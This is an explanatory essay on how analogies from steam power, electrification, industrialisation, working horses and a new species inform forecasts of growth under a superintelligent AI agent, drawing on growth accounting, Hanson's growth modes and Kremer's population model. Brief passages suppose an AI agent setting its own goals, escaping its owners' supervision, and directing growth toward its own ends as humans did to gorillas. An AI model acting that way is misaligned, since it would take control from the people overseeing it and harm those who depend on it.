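# Historical analogies for a superintelligent agent, and the limits on the growth it could bring

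## The question and the terms it needs

A general superintelligent agent is an AI system that would outperform the best humans at essentially all cognitive work and could pursue goals over long periods without step-by-step direction. Nobody has built one, so people forecast its effect on the economy using historical analogies such as the steam engine, the Industrial Revolution, countries that gained workers, and the fate of other animals once humans arrived. These analogies lead to very different answers about how fast an economy could grow and what would limit its growth.

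In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the forecasting group Epoch AI and of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that talking about an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power rose steeply, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also changed. Patel later offered an opposing view, asking why, once the intelligence exists, one couldn't go out to the desert and build a city of robot factories that build more robot factories. Besiroglu's co-founder Ege Erdil found this scenario more plausible than an explosion confined to software, though he doubted that such a small enclave could reproduce the supply chain behind a modern chip.

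Both founders expect growth of around 30% a year once AI can replace workers, compared with about 3% now. They disagree with Patel about the route to that growth. Much of the disagreement arises because, unlike an engine, a factory that builds factories might not need a person to run it.

### What superintelligence would add to human-level AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), describes a superintelligence as a mind of any kind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". A program that beats everyone at Go but can do nothing else does not qualify. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a higher bar. A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010,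 and would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The same report uses human-level AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), to mean AI with roughly the ability of the median person on most cognitive tasks.

These definitions describe ability and don't specify goals. A system that only answered questions could meet them, which is why the word "agent" matters. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) also allows that a superintelligence might set its own goals. Choosing a goal is a different capacity from pursuing one for years, and it has much more bearing on who ends up in charge.

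Today's systems fit none of these categories neatly. Genewein and colleagues report that they have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form a computer can check, and translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also find clear weaknesses in learning on the job, very long tasks and robust planning. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* calls this mix of strengths and weaknesses "jagged".

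Many estimates of AI-driven growth assume only human-level AI. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate that grew out of exchanges in 2023, Besiroglu assumes AI that can perform most or all of the tasks humans now perform. His rough calculation for Patel rests on the same premise. An H100, a widely used AI chip, costs around $30,000 and does about as much computation per second as some estimates give for a human brain. If it ran software as capable as a brain, it could earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year. It would soon earn enough to buy another H100, and the stock of such workers might double in about a year. The calculation leaves out power stations, chip factories, and the fall in wages that might follow once the chips were plentiful.

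Superintelligence would add mainly to discovery. Patel asked what a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would do for growth compared with a million ordinary people, and Erdil agreed that the effect would be much greater. Better researchers could find cheaper robots and better factory designs with fewer failed attempts, but the robots and factories would still have to be built. The limits that Genewein and colleagues list for any superintelligence include the time and energy needed to move matter and the fact that many experiments, such as those on organisms or economies, run in real time.

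Besiroglu does not find the concept of superintelligence very useful. He told Patel that growth could accelerate without any system that outperforms people at everything, and that such a system might change nothing if it were too slow or too expensive. He is right about growth, but the distinction matters more for control, because an owner can supervise workers of ordinary ability in ways that may fail with an agent whose plans the owner cannot follow.

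### Two explosions

The idea Besiroglu was attacking goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1959, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good expected that a capable enough machine would design a better one, after which people would no longer need to work. His famous statement of the idea came in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he considered a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

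Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides the reasoning into three premises, so that a critic can say which one fails. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human. Soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only in the absence of what he terms defeaters, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The third premise carries most of the weight, because a machine slightly better than its designers might find the next improvement harder than the last. (Good's own timetable, as Chalmers notes, had the machine arriving by 2000.)

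Good's loop involves only design work, with no mining or construction. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes a loop in software from one in chip design and one in chip production, where robots build the chip factories. The third loop is physical, and new chip factories take years to build. Extending it from chips to goods in general gives an industrial explosion, a feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, so that physical output rises very fast. Patel's desert is an example of an industrial explosion, while the horsepower remark was aimed at the intelligence explosion, so the two men were partly discussing different things.

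### Four analogies

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Steam power and electricity are the usual examples. If AI is one of them, its effects should spread over decades, because each adopter has to reorganize its work around it. People stay in charge, since someone has to buy an engine and decide what it will drive. The shortage is in the other things an invention needs before people can use it. Erdil reminded Patel that homes in about 1880 had no electricity, so Edison had to build power plants and lines before anyone could use his light bulb. In the most cautious version of this view, AI is a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. Genewein and colleagues leave this possibility open.

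Besiroglu prefers to compare AI with industrialisation as a whole. On this analogy, many sectors change together and the entire economy grows faster. Forecasters use the same comparison to define "transformative AI", which, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Many studies translate this into growth ten times as fast. Nobody directed industrialisation as a whole; firms, banks and governments each advanced their own part of it, and some countries industrialised decades before others. Erdil expects AI to spread unevenly too, with regulation separating fast places from slow ones. Whichever sector lags becomes the constraint on growth. The analogy is a poor guide to pace, even according to its supporters. Erdil called industrialisation "very slow"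 and suggested China around 2000 as a better comparison, though he forecasts even faster change from AI.

An AI system that can take over any job done at a computer looks more like a new employee than an engine. Firms already know how to take on staff, and Erdil estimates that a new worker becomes productive within about six months, even in a difficult job. With employers directing the work, growth could then keep pace with the supply of workers until machines, buildings and energy ran short. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* notes that such a worker is both labour and a manufactured product, and that economists have conflicting expectations for the two. They expect labour to keep its value as the population grows, because people find new productive things to do, but they expect a product to get cheaper as its makers gain experience.

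The last comparison is with a new species. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that even if people could switch thinking machines off, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". A common version of the comparison uses the mountain gorilla, whose survival depends on human goodwill, according to Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*. On this analogy, the new species grows as fast as it can reproduce and learn, and directs that growth towards its own ends. Its limits are energy, materials and space, which humans need too. Patel asked whether people in 2100 would stand to AI as other primates now stand to people. Besiroglu thought that AI systems would be too varied for the question to mean much. That answer is about the average system, and a particular system could still stand in that relation to people.

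### When an analogy fits

An analogy fits a question only if the two cases share the feature that produced the historical result. It is not enough for them to be similar in scale or to feel similarly new.

Electricity may have spread slowly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around motors. Erdil argues that an AI worker that slots into an existing job might escape that delay. Another possible cause is that power lines took years to build. AI faces the same kind of delay, since it needs data centres and the electricity to run them. If both causes slowed electricity, its history is relevant to the delay from building AI infrastructure but could overstate the delay from reorganising workplaces.

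Humans displaced gorillas and other animals partly because humans were smarter and partly because they had purposes of their own that required the land. A superintelligent agent is smarter than humans by definition. The comparison with gorillas can't settle whether it has purposes of its own, because that depends on how people build and train it.

### Rates, levels and doubling times

If output grows continuously at a rate g per year, it doubles in 0.693/g years (0.693 is ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2). If it grows at a rate r compounded once a year, it doubles in 0.693/ln(1 + r) years. The two formulas nearly agree at low rates, but at 30% the first gives 2.3 years and the second 2.6, so two authors may seem to disagree because they compound differently. The figures below use yearly compounding.

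| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

Patel suggested a growth rate of 10,000% a year for his desert, perhaps not too seriously. At that rate, output doubles every 55 days, and a robot economy that began with $1 million of output would reach about $100 trillion in four years. That is close to the output of the whole world today, so growth that fast could only be brief.

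A higher level of output differs from a higher growth rate. If an invention makes every worker 35% more productive and takes a decade to spread, it adds about three percentage points to annual growth over that decade. Growth then returns to its earlier rate, though output stays permanently higher than it would have been. For growth to stay faster, something has to keep raising output.

Erdil complains that economists confuse growth rates with levels. When they are told that growth might reach 30%, they ask how much better a haircut or a restaurant meal could get, which is a question about levels. His complaint is fair up to a point. Suppose output can never exceed a hundred times its present level. Growth of 3% a year would reach that ceiling in 156 years and growth of 30% in about 18, so the ceiling alone is no reason to accept the first path and reject the second. But it does limit how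 long fast growth can last.

Growth can also be hyperbolic, meaning that its rate rises with the size of the thing growing, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Chalmers quotes an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on superintelligence. AI researchers double computing speed in two years, then double it again in one year because they now think twice as fast, then again in six months. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Finite energy makes that impossible, and Genewein and colleagues expect friction to bend such curves into an S shape well before the limit. Economic history may contain a milder version, a sequence of growth modes, which are long periods of roughly steady exponential growth such as the farming and industrial eras.

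All these percentages need a caveat, because "real GDP is not a quantity", as the Stanford economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI. Statisticians combine changes in many goods, weighted by price, and a new good has no earlier price. The number of robots, or the energy they use, could therefore grow at a very different rate from measured output.

### Why labour has been the scarce input

Economists call an input accumulable if people can increase it by investing output in it. Machines are accumulable because a firm can sell this year's steel and buy another furnace. Human workers are not accumulable over a few years, because a child takes about two decades to raise and educate. Parents also do not decide whether to have children by comparing wages with the cost of capital.

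Erdil gave Patel rough figures that show why this matters. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, and a 1% increase in capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) raises it by about 0.3%. If those figures held for large changes, doubling an economy's capital without adding workers would raise output by only 23%. Doubling it again would add another 23% but take twice as much new capital. Doubling both capital and labour would raise output by 87%. In Erdil's account, China's boom was a massive build-up of capital without a comparable rise in the labour force, whereas an economy that could manufacture its workers could increase both. By the test of shared causes, China's record is therefore evidence about the effect of adding capital, but not about the effect of adding labour at a similar rate.

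How much the scarce input matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits total output, however plentiful the others become. A weak link is an essential task that improves more slowly than the rest. If AI took over all office work and no robot could fix a pipe, plumbing might become a weak link.

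If investment could increase every input, workers included, growth would depend on how quickly the economy could reproduce itself. Robots need steel, steel needs furnaces and power, and furnaces need robots to build them. John von Neumann worked out the general case. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its net output in the right proportions. Economists can estimate it from input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from the others.

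## What steam engines and electricity did to growth

Economic historians have measured how steam power and electricity affected growth, so anyone who compares AI with either can check the comparison against data. Steam added almost nothing to British productivity until about 60 years after James Watt patented his engine, and American factories had used electric motors for more than 30 years before their productivity surged. An AI that could do a person's whole job might raise productivity sooner, but that depends on what caused these delays.

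Bresnahan and Trajtenberg gave the standard account of general-purpose technologies in 1995. They described most of them as "enabling technologies", which create opportunities but leave users to develop the applications. Their central idea is innovational complementarity: improving a general-purpose technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it. Cheaper chips, for instance, bring benefits when other firms design products around them. Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw later proposed criteria that produce a list running from the waterwheel to the laser, but David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, doubt that there have been that many revolutions. The theory explains some delay, since users need time to invent, but it doesn't predict its length.

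### Measuring steam's contribution

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated what steam did for Britain using growth accounting, a method that divides the growth of output among its sources. Steam could raise output per worker in two ways. Firms could give each worker more steam power, or engineers could make the power cheaper and so free resources for other uses. The yearly contribution is the sum of the two:

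(steam's share of national income × growth of steam horsepower per worker) + (cost saving as a share of GDP ÷ number of years)

The income share serves as a weight because, in a competitive market, an input earns roughly what it adds to output.

From 1870 to 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew 3.9% a year and income from steam engines was 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of 0.09 percentage points a year. The yearly cost of one horsepower also fell, from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use in 1910, that saved about £38 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which adds 0.05 points a year when spread over the 40 years. Steam's total contribution to growth was therefore 0.14 percentage points a year.

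Crafts did the same sum for each period and added a similar one for railways, which ran entirely on steam at first.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total added to yearly growth of output per worker (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

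Compounded over the 150 years, these contributions raise output per worker by about 23%, and only about one percentage point of that came before 1830. On Crafts's figures, steam at its height accounted for about a quarter of the growth in output per worker, between 1830 and 1870, but that was well after the decades people usually have in mind when they credit the steam engine with the Industrial Revolution.

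The method can't show how much slower Britain would have grown without steam, because investors would have put their money into something else. It also leaves out spillovers, the benefits that reach firms without their paying for them. Crafts argues that spillovers were negligible before 1850, because canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow and inventors had developed the main advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. Spillovers may have been large after 1850, since better engines and steamships encouraged bigger factories and more specialised trade. Counting spillovers would make the late peak more pronounced.

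### Why steam took so long

Watt patented his engine in 1769. In 1830, British steam engines supplied 160,000 horsepower, only as much as water did, and made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

Much of the delay came from waiting for a better engine. Watt's design ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. For the same work, the older Newcomen engine needed 30 pounds of coal, Watt's needed 12.5, a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5, and one of the early twentieth needed 2. High pressure required stronger boilers, so it became worthwhile in textile mills only in the 1840s, and physicists did not explain why it worked so well until after 1850. A mill near Manchester paid about £20 a year for one horsepower of steam in both 1800 and 1830, so mill owners who could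 use a river had little reason to switch from water to steam.

Crafts's 2003 paper puts the lag after Watt's steam engine at about 80 years. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), dates the peak effect to about a hundred years after the invention. Neither figure is a good guide for AI, because steam improved slowly. Crafts remarks that the age of steam had nothing like Moore's law, the long run of rapid improvements in computer chips.

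Railways spread faster than stationary steam engines. The first major line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30% of GDP. Railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to growth in their first two decades, four times as much as stationary engines did in the same years. One likely reason is that railway companies were building new systems, while mill owners had to decide whether to replace waterwheels that still worked.

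### The electric motor and the factory

The electric motor is the better test of delays on the user's side, because it worked well long before it made much difference. Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first use of a motor to drive factory machinery to about 1883. Reliable motors of more than one horsepower followed in 1885. According to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990), electric motors still provided under 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899, and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Electric lighting was also slow to reach homes. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* (Faster, Please!) puts the share of residences using it at 3% at the turn of the century, two decades after the light bulb.

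Electric motors had to fit into factories built for steam power. In these factories, Devine writes, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the full length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine broke, the whole factory could stop. Workers spent much of their time oiling shafts and tightening belts.

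The first factory owners to buy large motors used them to turn the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old pulleys. The motor let the mill use cheap power from a dam upriver, but nothing else about the mill changed. In the next arrangement, group drive, each motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. Owners could remove the shafts altogether only with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor.

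Factories gained more from new buildings and layouts than from saving energy. With the heavy overhead equipment gone, walls no longer had to support it, so a factory could be light and have one storey. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, which moved materials through faster. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest.

The results of electrification showed up in the 1920s. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing less than 1% a year for some three decades. Thirteen of the fourteen main industry groups sped up, which suggests a common cause. Devine's figures show output per hour of work rising 72% over the decade. Output per unit of capital rose by half, after halving in the previous 40 years.

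David and Wright argue that owners waited mainly because their old factories still worked. Unit drive paid off best in a new building, and few owners would tear down a serviceable one for it. Electricity was also expensive until utilities built large central stations and regional networks, and prices fell sharply only after about 1914 to 1917. The good investment climate of the 1920s then encouraged firms to build.

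Labour markets changed at the same time. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier and kept workers longer. This suited electrified plants, where one careless worker could disrupt the whole production process. David and Wright treat the productivity surge as the combined result of two largely separate developments, so electric motors explain only part of it. Their evidence for the motors' contribution is a correlation: industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital.

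In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) draws the general lesson for computers, in answer to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He lists what a new general-purpose technology needs around it: plant and equipment, skills, forms of organisation, kinds of legal property, regulation, and new habits of mind. Getting all this in place "typically requires decades, rather than years", and some of the money goes into dead ends.

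Later events partly supported David's view. According to the estimates Crafts uses as a benchmark, computers, software and telecoms added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, and about 1.8 points between 1996 and 2001. Crafts, however, considers even the early contribution large, because steam never matched it in any period. The lag was about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, and it seems to have been shorter for computing. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they give no reason to treat 40 years as a minimum.

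### Power as one change among many

Besiroglu's "horsepower explosion" remark is based on the idea that the many changes of industrialisation made each other more useful. He told Patel that he expects AI to follow the same pattern, with very smart systems as "one part among very many different moving parts" behind faster growth.

The steam figures support him on the history. Between 1830 and 1907, the power that British industry drew from steam, water and wind grew from 350,000 to 9.8 million horsepower, doubling about every 16 years. Britain had a horsepower explosion, but GDP grew only about half as fast. Crafts considers it "surely misconceived" to explain nineteenth-century British growth mainly by steam.

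It's less clear that the argument applies to AI. Steam's contribution was small largely because engines' share of national income never exceeded 2.2%. Labour's share was about 60% in the accounts Crafts uses. If AI workers could replace labour in general and took over its weight in the formula, and their number per person grew only as fast as steam power did after 1870, at 3.9% a year, they would add 2.3 percentage points to yearly growth, compared with 0.09 for steam engines. This estimate is crude because the share would not stay at 60% if AI workers became cheap, but it shows that an input can be "one part among many" and still account for most of the growth. Besiroglu would probably agree, given how fast he expects growth to become.

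### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the history of electricity to AI. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean minor. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control, rather than as something like a separate species, and they expect its use to spread over decades.

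They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, and Narayanan gives an example of each in a slide presentation of the same title. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Firms turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters learn to use it, perhaps to write simple apps for themselves. Finally, organisations and laws adapt. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. They warn that the last stage can be slow, citing air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm in failing to modernise it.

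Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They expect slow effects even if capabilities continue to advance quickly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis. That position is consistent, but it leaves adoption data as almost the only evidence that could count against them in the near term. They also say that their framework may need revising beyond the future they describe, and they compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution who could usefully think about factories but not about computers. They think superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, so their forecast covers AI far better than today's but not what would happen if a general superintelligent agent did exist.

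Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor had neglected the possibility of AI improving AI. They answered that the main obstacles lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by redesigning itself. This answer is strong for hospitals and courts but weaker for a system that could run its own firm. Such a firm would have no old routines to change, though its customers and regulators still would.

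A later reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), accepts much of the argument about speed. It argues that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually, the change could differ in kind from any earlier one. The slowness of institutions reveals little about the technology they are absorbing or about the world 50 years on. Unlike earlier technologies, which gave human minds better tools, AI does some of the thinking itself. The reply also cites the precedent of chess, where Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together could beat the best computer alone. By around 2013, the person no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case in which speed of calculation decides the outcome. They predict that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people at tasks such as forecasting elections.

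The objection about kinds of change is logically valid, but it doesn't address how long the change would take. If organisations take 30 years to absorb a technology unlike any other, growth over those years may look much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Their forecast is weakest on the cause of the delay. Factories were slow to change because they had to fit new machines into work that people already did around older ones, and an AI that replaced the people might not face the same problem.

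### Would a substitute worker escape the delay?

Erdil replies that an AI worker could take an existing job as a new employee does. That would shorten or remove several of the old delays. A firm wouldn't have to scrap working machinery, and it would already have desks, accounts and procedures designed for someone who reads, writes and attends meetings.

The reply assumes that the AI can do the entire job, including the parts nobody has written down. Erdil himself told Patel that people mistake a job for its most visible task, and that a system that books flights would not replace a travel agent, who spends most of the day on other things. In April 2025, Besiroglu said AI might still lack, among other things, coherence over very long tasks, autonomy, and the ability to handle sights and sounds as a person does. At that time, Erdil expected a system able to do literally everything a remote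 worker does in about 2045, and Besiroglu expected one somewhat sooner. Until such a system exists, the electric motor remains a fair comparison, because firms have a tool that does only parts of jobs and must rearrange the remaining parts around it.

The AI must also be dependable enough to need no more supervision than a new employee. If a manager has to check every piece of its work, the manager's time limits how much the AI can do. Someone also has to answer for its mistakes, which is partly a legal matter.

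The electric motor was also a drop-in replacement at first. At Taftville it replaced an engine with hardly any disruption, and the mill gained cheaper power but none of the advantages of a new layout. An AI that fills an existing post could likewise spread quickly, while the larger gains wait for firms designed around it. But the first gain would be much bigger this time. Power was a small part of factory costs, whereas wages are the largest cost in the economy, so even replacing workers one for one would matter if the AI were cheap. Employers could also add AI workers by copying them.

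### Adoption so far

In August 2024, about 40% of US adults had used generative AI, within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% within three years. But most people used it rarely. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that it took up just 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875%. They add that the comparison favours AI because a computer cost far more than a chatbot account. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that smartphones and social media are closer parallels, since both spread within years, and that a survey of adults misses the use of AI inside companies' own software.

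Generative AI was used for 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours within about two years, while electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factory power 16 years after their first use. The top of the productivity range for AI, 0.875%, is close to the total that steam added to British output per worker between 1760 and 1830. These measures differ, and an hour spent using AI is not an hour of work done by AI. Even so, the 2024 figures for AI are high by the standards of either older technology, and they come from much weaker systems than those of 2026.

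Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is patchier but suggests that some delays are easy to remove. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in September 2025 that hardly anyone had been using OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after the first release. Users had to select these models from a menu, and use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the mode automatically. Programmers have already rearranged their jobs. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, some companies now write very little code by hand, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has written about 90% of its own code. Such changes are unusually easy in programming because the work is already digital and software can test much of the result, whereas hospitals and building sites have more in common with the factories of 1900.

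### The working horse

Growth figures for a technology don't show what happens to the input it replaces. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this issue for human labor. When machines replaced muscle, workers moved to jobs that used their brains, and it is hard to see where they would go once machines did that work too.

Horses had no other kind of work to move to, but for a long time steam engines left them enough of their existing work. Railways carried goods only as far as the station, and horses pulled them the rest of the way. Between 1840 and 1900, while steam spread across the United States, the number of horses and mules there grew several times over, to more than 20 million. For most of the nineteenth century, a forecaster who looked only at this trend would have concluded that engines were good for horses. Tractors, lorries and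 cars later took over the ploughing and short journeys that steam had left to animals, and by 1960 about 3 million horses and mules remained.

In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief argued that human workers would lose their central place in production much as horses lost theirs on the farm once tractors arrived. The economic historian Gregory Clark later argued that every horse could have kept its job at some wage, but that wage would have been too low to pay for its feed.

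The comparison with horses depends on the same condition as Erdil's reply. Horses did well while machines took over some of their tasks and badly once machines could take over nearly all of them, so the comparison suits an AI that can do whole jobs more than one that does only parts of them. The fall in horse numbers is a weaker guide to what would happen to people. Owners stopped breeding horses they had no use for, and horses owned nothing. People can own shares in the machines that replace them and can vote for a claim on what those machines produce, so a fall in the value of their labour need not leave them without an income.

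## What long-run growth data say about the Industrial Revolution

Steam explains only a small part of the speed-up in growth during the Industrial Revolution. To compare AI with industrialisation as a whole, forecasters look at world output over thousands of years. Crawford (2025), in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, estimates that world output grew by under 0.01% a year in the stone age, by less than 1% a year once people lived by farming, and by a few percent a year since industrialisation.

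Researchers disagree about whether this history consists of a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them, or of continuous acceleration in which the agricultural and industrial revolutions were just the fastest stretches. If growth came in jumps, another acceleration would require something as new as farming once was. If growth accelerated all along, further acceleration would be normal, and the steady growth of the last half-century would need explaining.

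### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the case for jumps in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until 2000). He began with estimates of world output that the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population estimates. De Long could do this because most people lived near subsistence until recently, so output was roughly proportional to population. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson instead used estimates from genetic evidence, which suggest that there were about 10,000 people two million years ago. The resulting series had 54 data points.

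He then looked for a few exponential curves that would reproduce the series when combined. A fast-growing activity can start very small inside a slow-growing economy and hardly affect the total until it becomes large. If x is the old mode and y the new one, Hanson's preferred formula for total output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where a determines how abrupt the changeover is. When a is 1, the two simply add up. A higher value means that the new mode replaces the old one sharply, and a value near 0 means that the two help each other and the change is gradual. The best fit had three modes.

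| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of output it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | over 9.2 by 2000 |

The fitted value of *a* was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. The higher value for farming makes sense because hunters and farmers competed for land. In the change to industry, better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools, so the old and new modes grew together for a long time. That is why industry does not become dominant in the fit until 2020.

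Each mode grew roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before it. For hunting, Hanson's comparison is the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. If the next mode is faster than industry by a similar factor, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson admits it is hard to see in detail how an economy could grow that fast.

The estimate is much less exact than it looks. Adding four exponentials fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, but gives a next doubling time of 18 days to four years. How the curves are joined can therefore change the answer by a factor of more than a hundred. Hanson (1998) announced an early version of the paper that June in *Long-Run Growth Trends* and gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson (2000) wrote that the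 pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

Hanson also tested both fits using only data up to 1900. The four-exponential sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the version he preferred predicted only 22-fold. Since he wrote, the preferred version has instead overestimated growth. It implies a rate of about 5.5% a year by 2020, halfway between the farming and industrial rates, but world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of less than 4% a year.

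### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) models a simple explanation for continuous acceleration. Inventing an idea takes the same resources however many people use it, and one person's use doesn't prevent anyone else's. A larger population has more potential inventors, so it should produce more ideas, and for most of history better ideas about growing food allowed more people to live.

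Kremer assumes a fixed amount of land. Output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is less than 1, because each extra farmer on the same land adds less than the one before. Output per person is therefore A ÷ p^(1−α). If people have more children whenever income rises above subsistence, population grows until income falls back to that level. A 1% improvement in technology then supports 1/(1−α) percent more people. Kremer considers one third a high estimate of 1−α, so 1% better technology supports at least 3% more people.

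He also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. The growth rate of technology is then g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Combining the two assumptions gives

growth rate of p = k × p, where k = g/(1−α)

A population twice as large therefore has twice the percentage growth rate, which makes the growth hyperbolic, like computing speed in Yudkowsky's example. The equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Since p grows by k × p² per year, 1/p falls by a constant k per year until it reaches zero, when p is infinite. The time left is one divided by the current growth rate. World population was growing at about 2% a year in 1960, which would have left about 50 years.

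Output can reach infinity in finite time even if its growth rate isn't fully proportional to its size. If output Y grows at a rate of k × Y^B, this happens whenever B is above 0, though a smaller B delays the date. Growth is exponential when B is 0 and slows down when B is below 0. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticizes this sensitivity, among other things, arguing that models of explosive growth depend on "knife edge" assumptions about returns.

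Kremer's population figures allow a rough check. If growth were exactly proportional to population, every number in the last column of this table would be the same.

| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth until the next estimate | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% | 9.9% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.3% |
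| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.7% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The fit is good from 1000 to 1960, apart from some centuries of plague and war when population stopped growing or fell, but it is poor before 1000. Population rose from 7 million to 170 million between 4000 BC and AD 1, yet its growth rate was no higher at the end than at the beginning. Those four thousand years look more like Hanson's steady farming mode.

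Kremer argues that ideas cross borders, so a country's technology depends little on its own population. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere. This is his answer to the objection that China and India had huge populations but did not have the fastest technological progress in recent centuries. A fair test of whether larger populations speed up technology therefore compares societies that had no contact with one another. Among those, the ones that started with more people had faster growth in both technology and population. There are few such societies, but this evidence doesn't depend on the shape of the world growth curve.

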